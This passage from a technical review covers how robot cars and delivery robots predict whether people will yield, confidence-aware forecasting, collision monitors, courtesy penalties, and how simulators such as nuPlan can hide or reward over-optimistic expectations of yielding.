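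Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared their method, which updates β, with two versions that fixed β at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people avoided a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the updating version almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer and took longer. When people turned towards an unknown goal, the three kept similar distances, but the updating version was several seconds faster.

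This forecast does not depend on the robot's plan, because Fisac and colleagues assume that the person does not react to the robot and that the robot must do all the avoiding. The model therefore cannot predict that people will yield, and the replayed walkers could not have yielded to the robot. The experiments support updating confidence, but they do not test it on a forecast that someone will yield.

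*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to make the same kind of forecast. The software moves 8,192 random samples forward in parallel on a graphics processor, instead of calculating a probability for every position a person could reach. It estimates β and the person's goal together. A ten-step forecast for one person takes 0.008 seconds, which is 300 times faster than plain Python on an ordinary processor, but only about 29 times faster than compiled code on the same processor.

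In a room 9.6 metres by 5.4 metres, a wheeled robot with this predictor drove among several people at up to 1.1 metres per second. The software updated forecasts for five people 11 times a second. With a different planner and fewer possible goals, it updated forecasts for two people 45 times a second. Lu and colleagues reported some near misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to people moving differently from the model. They also noticed people often adjusting to the robot, which the forecast does not account for.

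### Doubting that the person is reacting

When a robot has low confidence in its model of how a person walks, its forecast must allow for the person going almost anywhere. At the junction, the robot may have a narrower reason for doubt, which is that the driver is driving predictably but not reacting to it. The forecast should then give more weight to the driver carrying on, without spreading in every direction.

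Suppose the predictor gives a 98 per cent chance that the driver will yield to the entering car. Of the drivers who will yield, 80 per cent start to brake within a second, and those who will not yield never brake. After one second without braking, the chance that this driver will yield is

0.98 × 0.2 / (0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02) = 0.91

With the first set of junction costs, entering is worthwhile only if the probability that the driver will yield is above about 97 per cent, so the robot should give up the entry if it still can. But the revised forecast still contains the original error. If only 90 per cent of drivers yield, the correct figure after that second is 64 per cent.

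Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) estimate both kinds of doubt together in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*. In their model, the driver can be a follower, who responds to the robot's plan, or a leader, who expects the robot to respond. The model considers three values of β for each role. Only the follower's forecast depends on the robot's plan.

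The estimates feed a safety monitor, which takes control from the planner when a collision might otherwise become unavoidable. A worst-case monitor guards against everything the driver could physically do. Tian and colleagues' monitor ignores actions that are very improbable under the current estimates, and guards against more actions as confidence falls. They tested it in simulated roundabout merges:

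| Monitor | Simulated driver | Override rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Reacts as modelled | 23.3 | 0% |
| Role and confidence | Reacts as modelled | 4.7 | 0% |
| Confidence only, no reactions in the model | Reacts as modelled | 24.7 | 0% |
| Worst case | Distracted | 42.1 | 0% |
| Role and confidence | Distracted | 41.7 | 0% |
| Role only, no confidence | Distracted | 11.3 | 25% |

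Without the confidence estimate, the monitor kept relying on a reaction model that did not fit the distracted driver, and the cars collided in a quarter of encounters. The third row shows the reverse problem, in which a model without reactions cannot predict that a driver will slow for the robot. Yielding therefore lowers confidence in the model, and the monitor intervenes about as often as in the worst case.

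*AVOCADO* (Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues, 2024) estimates cooperation without a learned predictor, for robots moving among pedestrians and other robots. It calculates the smallest change in relative velocity that would prevent a collision, then estimates the share α, between 0 and 1, that the person is contributing. The robot supplies the remaining 1 − α. If the person walks straight on, α falls and the robot makes more of the change. The estimate responds most strongly when a collision is near. AVOCADO does not forecast how people will respond to candidate plans, but it can still be too optimistic because its published formula uses only the size of the person's velocity change along the relevant direction. A change the wrong way would therefore also count as cooperation.

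### The distance needed to stop

Evidence that a driver is not yielding helps only if the robot can still act on it. A robot car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 8 metres per second with braking of 4 metres per second squared, this is 8 metres. If the software takes half a second to detect the problem and engage the brakes, the car covers another 4 metres, so it must receive the evidence at least 12 metres before the point where the paths cross. If it starts braking only 5 metres before that point, it will still be moving at 4.9 metres per second when it gets there.

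A driver who intends to yield may show little sign of it by the time the robot has to decide. Suppose the driver is travelling at 10 metres per second and, without braking, would reach the crossing point at the same moment as the robot. To stop just short of it with gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared, the driver has to start braking 1.67 seconds before that moment. The robot has to decide 1.5 seconds before it. By then the driver has braked for only 0.17 seconds and slowed by half a metre per second, which the robot could easily miss.

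Approaching slowly gives the robot more time to observe the person and less distance to cover before it stops, which is one reason to do so in a plan that branches on the person's response. At 2 metres per second, the robot travels one metre during the delay and only half a metre while braking.

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated how soon a confidence-aware predictor could become 90 per cent sure that its model did not fit a person. They simulated someone walking slowly through a bookshop, with an observation about every 0.45 seconds. When the predictor started with even odds that its model fitted, the shortest possible time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. Detection was quick in open space, where the person could turn directly away from the expected goal. It took longer in a cramped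 corner, where every available step fitted the model, and when the predictor started with high confidence in its model.

A car moving at 8 metres per second covers 7 to 22 metres in those times. The figures are for a pedestrian model and would not carry over exactly to drivers, but they are best cases, in which the person acts in whatever way reveals the error soonest.

Bajcsy and colleagues also simulated a robot car turning left when an oncoming driver might either turn or go straight. One planner committed to a single forecast after 0.33 seconds. When it started with equal odds on the two possibilities, the cars overlapped by 0.76 metres on average at their closest. Another planner guarded against both possibilities for the longest time it might take to tell which was correct. It kept an average gap of 0.55 metres and finished 3.4 metres from its goal, compared with 6.9 metres for a planner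 that guarded against both throughout.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) added a confidence estimate to a version of Trajectron++ that received the robot's past movements but not its plan. When a driver's actions fitted the forecast badly, the software widened the forecast range of acceleration and steering by a factor of up to nearly six. It then calculated everywhere the driver could reach in the next three seconds, and the robot braked if its path crossed that area.

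In one scene, the robot approached an intersection at 21 metres per second with the right of way. A driver waiting at a stop sign pulled out too early, but Trajectron++ forecast that the car would stay put, as the cars around it did. With the confidence estimate, the robot detected the conflict 47.8 metres before its stop line and stopped in time. Without the estimate, the robot detected it only 5.83 metres before the line and collided with the car, since stopping would have taken 22 metres even at the robot's maximum braking of 10 metres per second squared.

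A second scene, in which a driver made an unexpected U-turn, had a similar result. Nakamura and Bansal chose both scenes because they expected the predictor to do badly in them, and they tuned the lowest confidence level by hand on the same scenes. The results show that earlier detection can prevent a crash, but not how often the robot would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

### Comparing how uncertain the responses are

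A planner can also take uncertainty into account before anyone fails to yield. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, from August 2026, compares the range of likely responses to each plan. It uses path-integral control, which builds a plan from many random variations:

1. The planner makes many altered copies of its previous sequence of acceleration and steering commands.
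2. It groups similar copies and asks the predictor for several possible responses to one representative of each group.
3. It weights each response by the probability the predictor gave to it, and updates the weights at every step of the forecast.
4. It adds a cost for the chance of a collision, and a further large cost if that chance exceeds a limit.
5. It averages all the sequences, giving one with total cost S a weight proportional to exp(−S/τ), where a smaller τ favours the best sequences more strongly.

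If people might respond to a plan in several ways, some of their predicted positions will probably overlap the robot's path and make the plan score worse. A small assertive move can score better if the predictor expects it to draw a clear response. The paper calls this probing. Once the driver has responded, the predictor includes that response in the input for its next forecast.

The researchers compared five planners in nuPlan, with simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. All five used the same predictor and path-integral search, and each ran 20 times per situation.

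| How the planner used forecasts | On-ramp collisions | Left-turn collisions | Left-turn deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several responses per plan, changing weights | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Forecasts that ignored the plan | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Forecasts for the previous plan only | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Only the most likely response to each plan | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Several responses per plan, fixed weights | 15% | 10% | 30% |

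The paper attributes the on-ramp collisions in the last three rows to forecasts that overestimated cooperation. For example, a planner that keeps only the most likely response ignores a minority of drivers who would not yield. But a 5 per cent collision rate is one collision in 20 runs, and no collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent.

The full method can still choose an over-optimistic plan. Each sampled sequence is fixed from start to finish, so probing improves a plan's score only if the predictor predicts that the driver will keep clear. If that prediction is wrong, the method rates the assertive move as safer than it is.

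The weights may add to the error. The software draws responses according to their probability and then weights them by that probability again, so likely responses count too heavily. In a simplified case with two possible responses and many draws, yielding would receive about 94 per cent of the weight if its probability were 80 per cent.

### BIBeR

Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, use confidence to control how strongly a planner expects others to adapt. Their planner, BIBeR, starts with 128 candidate plans for the robot car and five forecast trajectories for each nearby vehicle. The predictor makes these forecasts without the robot's plan. BIBeR then goes through ten rounds in which it adjusts the weights of every vehicle's trajectories in turn:

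new weight = old weight × exp(c × R)

R scores the trajectory against the other vehicles' current weights, penalising collisions and near misses. For another driver, c is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the adjusted forecast describes that driver better than the original. A trajectory that conflicts with the robot's likely plans loses weight, so the forecast shifts towards yielding.

The software updates c by comparing the driver's observed position with the most likely trajectory in each forecast. If the driver carried on when the adjusted forecast had them braking, c falls and later adjustments become weaker. At c = 0, BIBeR plans around the original forecast.

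Suppose the original forecast gives a 40 per cent chance of yielding and, in every round, carrying on scores 1.5 points worse than yielding. With c = 1, the chance of yielding rises to 75 per cent after one round and almost 100 per cent after ten. With c = 0.1, it takes ten rounds to reach 75 per cent. The size of this shift depends on penalties the researchers set, which have no direct link to how often real drivers yield.

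BIBeR adjusts the robot's weights first, so the other drivers adapt to the robot. Performance dropped considerably when BIBeR adjusted the robot's weights last. Distelzweig and colleagues also preferred separate forecasts for each driver because these let BIBeR select the interaction that suits the robot best. That selection carries some of the same risk as choosing the other driver's response.

In 30 lane-change scenes with traffic simulated by a learned model, BIBeR scored 70.03, compared with 63.40 for a planner that generated candidates the same way but assumed constant velocities. BIBeR kept within the time-to-collision limit in 26 scenes, and the other planner did so in 20. Turning on the confidence estimate improved time-to-collision scores, especially in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other measures. The software was too slow to replan ten times a second, although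 two rounds worked nearly as well as ten.

### When doubt freezes the robot

A robot that abandons its forecast too easily will stop for people who were about to yield. Suppose 900 of 1,000 drivers will yield, and 80 per cent of those have started to brake after one second. If the robot stops for every driver who has not started to brake by then, it stops correctly for the 100 who will not yield and needlessly for 180 who would have. If 96 per cent have started to brake after two seconds, waiting until then cuts the needless stops to 36. But at 8 metres per second, the robot travels another 8 metres during the extra second, which is its whole braking distance.

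When the robot stops, the result can also appear to confirm the doubt that the driver will yield. Once the robot brakes, a driver who was about to yield has no reason to slow down and may carry on. A model that ignores the robot's movements could count this as further evidence that the driver never yields. A model of responsiveness should compare the driver's behaviour with the expected response to the robot's actual movements, including its braking.

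Lu and colleagues ran into the freezing problem when several people were in the room. The forecasts covered most of the free floor, and the robot became too cautious. They narrowed the forecasts by ruling out high walking speeds for anyone the camera detected as standing still. This freed up space but left the robot less prepared for someone who suddenly started walking.

How quickly confidence returns also matters. In Nakamura and Bansal's U-turn scene, confidence dropped equally fast at every minimum level they tried, but took longer to recover when the minimum was higher. Even a monitor that adapts well may be more cautious than people are. When Tian and colleagues replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, some drivers entered situations that the team's monitor would have treated as unsafe.

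## When people do yield: measuring what the plan asks of them

A robot can also push in because it correctly expects people to let it. Suppose 98 per cent of approaching drivers at the junction yield to a car that enters, and the predictor gives that figure. With the first set of junction costs (1 for a successful entry, 100 for a failed one, 4 for waiting), entering has an expected cost of 2.98, so the planner enters. The forecast is accurate and the plan is not over-optimistic, but the other driver has to brake, and the planner's costs don't include that.

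A better predictor would make the robot wait if only 90 per cent of drivers yielded, but not if the 98 per cent figure is correct. It may even make the robot more assertive, because a planner that no longer underestimates people's willingness to yield finds more chances to go first. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) describes such a shift. Cars that predicted people's movements and kept out of the way had been too conservative, while cars that took people's reactions into account when planning had started to cut people off.

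### A car that planned to make drivers react

Sadigh and colleagues built their 2016 planner to use drivers' reactions deliberately. The car merged in front of a driver, backed up at an intersection, and blocked two lanes so that a driver would move to a third. These manoeuvres came from the planner's search and were not programmed by hand. In the user study, people drove the other car, and the results suggested that the robot could bring about the changes it planned for.

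A longer account of the work, by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, found this planner more efficient than one that treated people as moving obstacles. It also covers a car that acts partly to learn about the driver. The poster by Sadigh and colleagues gives this car's reward as

(uncertainty about the driver before the action − uncertainty after it) + λ × (reward for reaching the goal)

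A car with this reward may edge into an intersection to find out how attentive another driver is. That driver may then have to brake, even if the car gains only information.

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes the Sadigh group's evaluation as a test with eight people, attentive or distracted, in a simulator with a top-down view. The group's systematic analysis covered only coarse outcomes such as whether the person yielded, not how hard people had to brake or how they felt about it.

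Scarì and colleagues therefore tested a modified version of the controller with 20 drivers in virtual reality. The drivers worked in pairs on a highway merge and believed they were always meeting each other, but in half the trials the other car was automated. When participants drove on the highway, the automated car did not merge ahead of them significantly more or less often than a human driver did. When participants joined from the ramp, they merged ahead of the automated car less often than ahead of a human.

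People also spent more time watching the automated car and felt safe less often after meeting it. Collisions occurred in about 3 per cent of trials with the automated car and 1 per cent of trials between people, though the difference was not statistically significant. One participant reported being "much more careful" around the automated cars and letting them go ahead, which would count as a success for the planner if the only measure were who yielded.

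### Comparing forecasts with and without the plan

A planner can measure how much a candidate plan depends on yielding by scoring it twice. The first score uses the forecast of how people will respond to the plan. The second uses a forecast of how they would move if the robot were absent or did something neutral, such as staying where it is. The difference is the plan's reliance on people's reactions:

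reliance(r) = (cost of r if people move as they would without it) − (cost of r if they respond as forecast)

Suppose 10 per cent of drivers would slow down at the junction anyway, and the predictor forecasts that 98 per cent will slow if the robot enters. Entering has an expected cost of 90.1 if 10 per cent slow and 2.98 if 98 per cent do, so its reliance, the difference between the two, is about 87. Waiting costs 4 in both cases, so its reliance is zero. Entering a gap so long that nobody has to slow down also has a reliance of zero. A high reliance identifies a plan that would go badly if the forecast were wrong, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong.

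Tolstaya and colleagues compare the forecasts themselves instead of the costs. Their score for a plan r is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(r) = Σ p(h | x, r) × ln [ p(h | x, r) / p(h | x) ]

The sum runs over the other driver's possible movements h. If the plan doesn't change the forecast, the score is zero. If the plan raises the chance of yielding from 40 to 90 per cent, the score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6), or 0.55.

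The score does not show who benefits from the change. A robot that slows to let the driver through might lower the driver's chance of yielding from 60 to 10 per cent, and this plan would also score 0.55. A planner that penalised all high scores would discourage the robot from giving way as much as from pushing in.

Any error in the conditional forecast also carries over to the score. In the earlier example where the driver acts before the robot moves, the conditional forecast is 93 per cent and the true figure is 40 per cent, so the plan scores 0.63 even though it has no influence on the driver. The interventional forecast would give the correct score of zero. Tolstaya and colleagues show a similar case from their recordings, in which two cars in parallel lanes slow for the same traffic light and receive a high score. They acknowledge that their model does not separate correlation from causation.

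To rate a pair of road users before either has a plan, they average D(r) over the first one's likely trajectories. This average is the mutual information between the two futures. It is the same in both directions, so it does not indicate which road user influences the other. Across about 8.9 million pairs, a high value tended to go with a large gain in accuracy from knowing the first one's future. But a future leak can also produce such a gain, so this result does not confirm that the score measures influence.

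Li, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation*, train a predictor on simulated traffic that contains no robot car, then keep it fixed while they train the robot's driving policy. For each nearby road user, the software compares this predictor's forecast with one that includes the robot. The size of the difference is that road user's influence score, and training gives more weight to forecast errors for road users with high scores.

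This comparison is easier to interpret in a simulator, which can run the same kind of traffic without the robot. On a real road, recordings without a robot car come from other days and other traffic, so some of the difference between the two forecasts may not be due to the robot. Li and colleagues use the score to improve and explain the robot's decisions, not to limit how much the robot may inconvenience anyone.

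### Predicting when a robot will make pedestrians change course

For robots among pedestrians, Peddi and Bezzo (2021), in *Interpretable Run-Time Prediction and Planning in Co-Robotic Environments*, built a monitor that predicts whether a robot will interfere with someone's path. Interference means that the person has to move more than a set distance away from the path they intended to take. The monitor works as follows:

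1. The software measures eight quantities for each person, including relative position, both speeds and how quickly the gap is closing.
2. It finds recorded encounters with similar values and builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that sorts them into interfering and not interfering.
3. If the tree predicts interference, the software builds a second tree that tests only the robot's speed and lane, since the robot does not control the other quantities.
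4. It selects the speed and lane with the lowest estimated chance of interference, and the robot changes to them.

In one simulated example, a person 4.9 metres away is walking at 1 metre per second, and the robot is moving at 0.6 metres per second. The first tree predicts interference, and the second recommends that the robot stay in its lane and slow to below 0.25 metres per second.

In the training runs, the robot did not react to people, so its movements were not evidence of what people had already done. This avoids the main error in recordings of human drivers. The simulated people were programmed to react whenever the robot came within a fixed distance, so the monitor can learn little from the simulated data except what that distance is. The method also treats every large deviation as something the robot should prevent. In a crowd, every speed and lane may disturb someone, and the robot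 then falls back on moving very slowly.

### Charging the robot for the delay it causes

Sun and colleagues add the other person's inconvenience to the planner's cost, so the robot can still impose on someone if it gains enough by doing so:

total cost = robot's own cost + λ × max(0, person's cost under the plan − person's cost in a baseline)

The second part is the courtesy term, and λ sets its weight. The robot pays for making the person worse off than in the baseline but earns nothing for making them better off. Sun and colleagues consider three baselines:

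- The robot is not there.
- The robot does whatever is best for the person.
- The robot carries on as it was.

This example shows how much the baseline matters. A pedestrian is waiting to cross a road as a robot car approaches, with a faster car stuck behind it. If the robot keeps its speed, the pedestrian has to let both cars pass and gets across after 9 seconds. If the robot slows, it also holds back the other car, and the pedestrian gets across after 5 seconds, but the robot loses 3 seconds. Without the robot, the faster car would have passed sooner and the pedestrian would have gotten across after 7 seconds.

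With λ = 1, slowing has a total cost of 3 under every baseline, because it never leaves the pedestrian worse off. The cost of keeping speed is the charge alone:

| Baseline | Pedestrian's time in the baseline | Charge for keeping speed | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot absent | 7 s | 2 s | Keep speed |
| Robot helps as much as possible | 5 s | 4 s | Slow down |
| Robot carries on as it was | 9 s | 0 s | Keep speed |

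If λ is 2, the robot also slows down under the first baseline, since the charge doubles to 4. Under the third baseline, no value of λ makes it slow down.

Sun and colleagues found the same dependence in simulation, with a robot driving straight on and a human driver turning right into its path. The robot went first when the baseline was the robot carrying on as before, and slowed for the driver under the other two. This third baseline favours a robot that is already moving fast. Because the planner recalculates the baseline at every step, an assertive approach at one step becomes the standard for judging the next. None of the baselines accounts for right of way.

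In simulated lane changes, raising λ made the robot leave a larger gap when it merged ahead of a driver. At a higher starting speed, a courteous robot merged behind the driver instead. In a left turn across a driver's path, a robot without the courtesy term turned at once and forced the driver to brake, while a courteous robot waited.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether people drive this way. They estimated cost functions with and without the courtesy term from 100 recorded lane changes on a California highway, then used them to reproduce 53 others. The cost functions with the term matched the drivers' behavior more closely. If drivers do avoid inconveniencing each other, the recordings will mostly contain cases in which yielding was only a small inconvenience to the other person. A predictor trained on them may then overestimate how readily people will yield when a robot's plan would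 inconvenience them more.

A courtesy term does not correct a false forecast, because the planner calculates the penalty from the predicted response. At the junction, suppose the predictor gives a 98 per cent chance that the driver will yield, when the true chance is 90 per cent. A penalty of 2 units whenever the driver yields would raise the predicted cost of entering from 2.98 to 4.94, and the robot would wait. A penalty of 0.5 would raise it only to 3.47, and the robot would still enter by mistake. Sun and colleagues say the right weight is hard to set. Their robot was also courteous to only one person at a time, and in one scene it backed up to block another car so that this person could pass.

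### Whether people yield to robots as they do to human drivers

A predictor trained on human driving can give the wrong yield rate for a robot because people treat robots differently from human drivers. The evidence so far suggests that people yield more to robots in some encounters and less in others.

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, had 50 New York drivers meet automated cars at virtual intersections. Each driver met three kinds of car: one that always tried to yield, one that never yielded, and one that copied the yielding decisions of human drivers. The cars matched the participant's speed on the approach so that both would arrive at about the same time. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, published counts of who crossed first, which give these shares:

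| Automated car | Went first when it had right of way | Went first when the participant had it | Went first in all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 96% (68 of 71) | 95% (70 of 74) | 95% (185 of 195) |
| Human-like | 55% (41 of 75) | 31% (23 of 75) | 42% (84 of 200) |
| Tries to yield | 28% (21 of 75) | 19% (14 of 75) | 24% (48 of 199) |

The last column includes an intersection where the right of way was unclear. Right of way made a large difference for the human-like car and almost none for the car that never yielded. A prediction that people would let that car through would have been correct about 19 times in 20, even when the participants had priority.

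The experiment deliberately varied the car's behaviour, so the result does not depend on what recorded drivers did. But a crash in virtual reality hurts nobody, so real drivers might respond differently. A car that goes first also doesn't always delay the other driver. In one left-turn scenario, Broaddus and colleagues' model of the responses indicated that the car cleared the intersection quickly enough that the participant didn't need to brake. Yang and colleagues found that the human-like car caused less stress and hesitation than the other two.

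On real roads, drivers seem to leave less room when they cut in ahead of robot cars than ahead of human-driven vehicles. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars with 3,172 ahead of nearby human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for the human-driven vehicles. In a subset where the vehicles being cut in on had similar speeds, the medians were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

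Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers either exploit the Waymo car's caution or have learned that it brakes reliably. They also take the higher relative speed of the cars that cut in ahead of it as a sign that drivers expect it to make room. However, most of those cars were faster than the Waymo car and were pulling away from it, which makes a short gap less dangerous. The subset was not matched on relative speed, so relative speed could explain some of the difference. Gaps under 5 metres were actually less common ahead of the Waymo car (9.1 per cent against 14.4).

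If the difference is real, a predictor trained only on encounters between human drivers will overestimate how much room people leave a robot. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend planning for at least 2 metres less space. Waymo's recordings contain both kinds of encounter, so a predictor could learn the difference if its input identifies which car is the robot.

Pedestrians seem to do most of the yielding on pavements. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports fieldwork in which people usually stepped aside, slowed or changed direction for delivery robots, while the robots kept to their course. When a person was in the way, the robots honked or played a message asking to pass, but they silently went round dogs, signs and boxes. The researchers call the expectation that people will make way "robot privilege". *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), based on walking alongside delivery robots,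 also found that the robots rarely moved first to avoid anyone. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that video studies of robots in public repeatedly show bystanders clearing space for them.

These observations suggest that a predictor trained only on pedestrians avoiding each other could underestimate how often people will step aside for a delivery robot. The observations do not include a yield rate or a matched comparison with how people make way for each other. Training on the robots' own recordings would correct the underestimate, but the planner could then rely even more on people stepping aside. The forecast would be accurate partly because earlier robots had left people little choice but to move.

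People may also change their behaviour once they recognise a robot. In the merging experiment by Scarì and colleagues, the automated cars had their own colours, which the instructions did not mention. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours drove differently. Five of them said they responded by taking the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven said they became more cautious. A yield rate measured when a robot is new to an area may therefore rise or fall as people learn to recognise it.

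### When relying on cooperation is normal

In heavy traffic, a planner has to rely on other people to some extent. Isele (2019), in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, simulated merges in which the average gap between cars was as small as 2.4 metres and each car was 4.8 metres long. No car can enter such a gap unless another driver widens it, so a planner that never counts on cooperation may wait indefinitely. Pedestrians also avoid each other by both giving way a little, and in Trautman's dining-hall trials the planner that modelled this was the safer one.

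Waiting to avoid delaying one driver can also cause more delay overall. Suppose a robot car at the front of a ramp could merge now and delay one driver by 2 seconds, or wait 20 seconds for a clear gap. If four cars are queuing behind the robot, waiting delays the five cars by a total of 100 seconds. A courtesy term that counted only the driver on the main road would leave out the delay to the four people behind.

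Isele's planner lets the robot begin a merge before it is clear that the other driver will yield, but only if the robot can still slow down and return to its own lane. The planner estimates each driver's willingness to yield, starting at 50 per cent and updating the estimate as the driver responds. It then discards any action that would cause a collision if the driver did not yield, however unlikely that is predicted to be. Isele warns that a response missing from the predictions could still be dangerous.

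Keeping a way out protects against a collision when the robot wrongly expects someone to yield. The robot can still make people brake often when it is right, so the planner would still need a penalty for the delay the robot causes.

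## Tests that reveal or hide false expectations of yielding

A test can reveal a false expectation of yielding only if the robot carries out its plan and the other person is free not to yield. Recordings meet neither condition, because each shows only how people responded to the plan a human driver followed. Researchers can still score forecasts for that plan, but those scores favour models with a future leak, as explained earlier.

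How closely a planner matches recorded human driving is also a poor guide to how well it drives. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for both on the nuPlan benchmark. PDM-Open, which uses only the robot's own motion and its lane, scored 86 out of 100 for matching the human driver and 55 for driving in responsive traffic. The rule-based PDM-Closed scored 42 and 93 on the same two measures.

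### Traffic that replays a recording

nuPlan contains 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its simulator starts from a recorded scene and lets a planner drive the robot car from there for 15 seconds. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe two ways of moving the other vehicles. In the first, every vehicle repeats its recorded movements whatever the robot does.

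A replayed driver yields only where the recorded driver did. If the robot enters the junction when the human driver it replaces did, the approaching car slows down again, but if it enters when the human waited, the car drives into it. Replay can therefore show that a plan needed somebody to yield, but not whether a person would have done so. Replay can also penalize caution because, as *CaRL* (2025) notes, replayed traffic can hit a robot that stays still. This can happen, for instance, when the car behind repeats a track from a drive in which the car ahead moved off.

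### Traffic that follows a formula

In nuPlan's reactive mode, vehicles follow the centre of their lane at speeds set by the intelligent driver model (IDM), but pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded paths. Karnchanachari and colleagues chose not to make them reactive because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". A simulated pedestrian waits only where the recorded one waited, so the benchmark cannot test a prediction that a pedestrian will make room for the robot.

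For vehicles, the standard IDM formula gives the acceleration as

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

In this formula, v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv is the speed at which that gap is closing. The other symbols are fixed settings for acceleration (a), comfortable braking (b), minimum gap (s₀) and following time (T).

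Suppose the robot drives at 8 metres per second and wants to cut in ahead of a car doing 10 in the next lane. The settings are a = 1, b = 2, s₀ = 2, T = 1.5 and v₀ = 15. While the robot signals and edges across, it is not yet the vehicle ahead, so the last term of the IDM formula is zero and the other car accelerates at 0.8 metres per second squared. The robot then enters the lane with a gap of 6 metres. Now s* is about 24 metres, and the formula gives braking of about 15 metres per second squared, more than real brakes can deliver. Hagedorn and colleagues describe the same behaviour in nuPlan, where IDM vehicles do not react to an attempted lane change and then brake too hard when the robot merges anyway.

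The formula has no term for a driver's willingness to yield, so the car behind always brakes once the robot is in the lane. A planner that expects every driver to make room therefore passes this test. A human driver who kept going would reach the robot after three seconds. Even then, the collision might not count as the robot's fault, because the at-fault cases that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) list for nuPlan do not include being hit from behind.

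The scoring rule also favours the cut-in. nuPlan takes a weighted average of time-to-collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed limits (4) and comfort (2), then multiplies it by factors that fall to a half or zero for serious failures such as an at-fault collision. If the cut-in gets full marks on every measure, it scores 100, while waiting scores 87.5 if it gets 60 per cent for progress and full marks on the rest. The other driver's emergency braking does not lower the score, because comfort covers only the robot's own passengers.

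IDM traffic can also be less cooperative than people. A real driver may open a gap when the robot signals, whereas the IDM car in the example speeds up. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows an IDM car forcing its way through a junction without interacting with the robot. The same traffic model can therefore reward a planner that wrongly expects other cars to yield in a cut-in and penalise one that rightly expects it at a junction.

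### Learned traffic and the order of the planners

Two studies from late 2025 replaced nuPlan's IDM vehicles with learned ones. Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART, the step-by-step model introduced earlier. Peng and colleagues used a diffusion model for the vehicles most likely to interact with the robot and replayed the recordings for the rest. Both tested planners on Test14-hard, the scenes on which PDM-Closed does worst. The two studies' IDM scores agree to within about a point, so the table gives only those from Hagedorn and colleagues.

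| Planner | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Diffusion traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 | 74 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76 | 72 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 | 63 | 76 |
| IDM planner (rules) | 62 | 55 | 57 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 | 58 | 73 |
| Recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 86 |

SMART traffic lowered nearly every score but hardly changed the planners' ranking. Diffusion traffic put the two imitation planners ahead of the rule-based ones. Both research groups present their traffic as more realistic than IDM, yet their results differ on which planners are better. One possible reason is that the diffusion simulator keeps traffic closer to the recordings, which would favour planners that imitate recorded drivers. The large increase in the recorded human path's score fits this explanation, but neither study tested it.

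The planners' ranking changed much more in dense lane changes. Hagedorn and colleagues tested ten such scenes. DTPP, which conditions its forecasts on the robot's plan, scored 73 in IDM traffic, second among 13 planners, but 24 in SMART traffic, where it came ninth. The IDM planner, which only follows the car ahead, dropped less, from 63 to 53, and moved from fourth to first. DTPP's drop could be explained by a false expectation that drivers would make room. But Hagedorn and colleagues consider many of these lane changes impossible in SMART traffic, and they did not compare DTPP's forecasts with what the drivers did.

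IDM traffic can also hide the value of modelling reactions. Distelzweig and colleagues compared their BIBeR planner with SPDM, the constant-velocity planner mentioned earlier. On 30 lane changes in IDM traffic, SPDM scored 84.07 and BIBeR 81.17. In SMART traffic, BIBeR led by more than six points.

Learned traffic can still leave out drivers who would not yield. Hagedorn and colleagues made their simulation repeatable by always selecting SMART's most probable next movement. If SMART gives a 60 per cent chance that a driver will brake at some moment, the simulated driver always brakes, and the test never includes the 40 per cent of cases in which the driver would have kept going. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest less predictable traffic as a next step.

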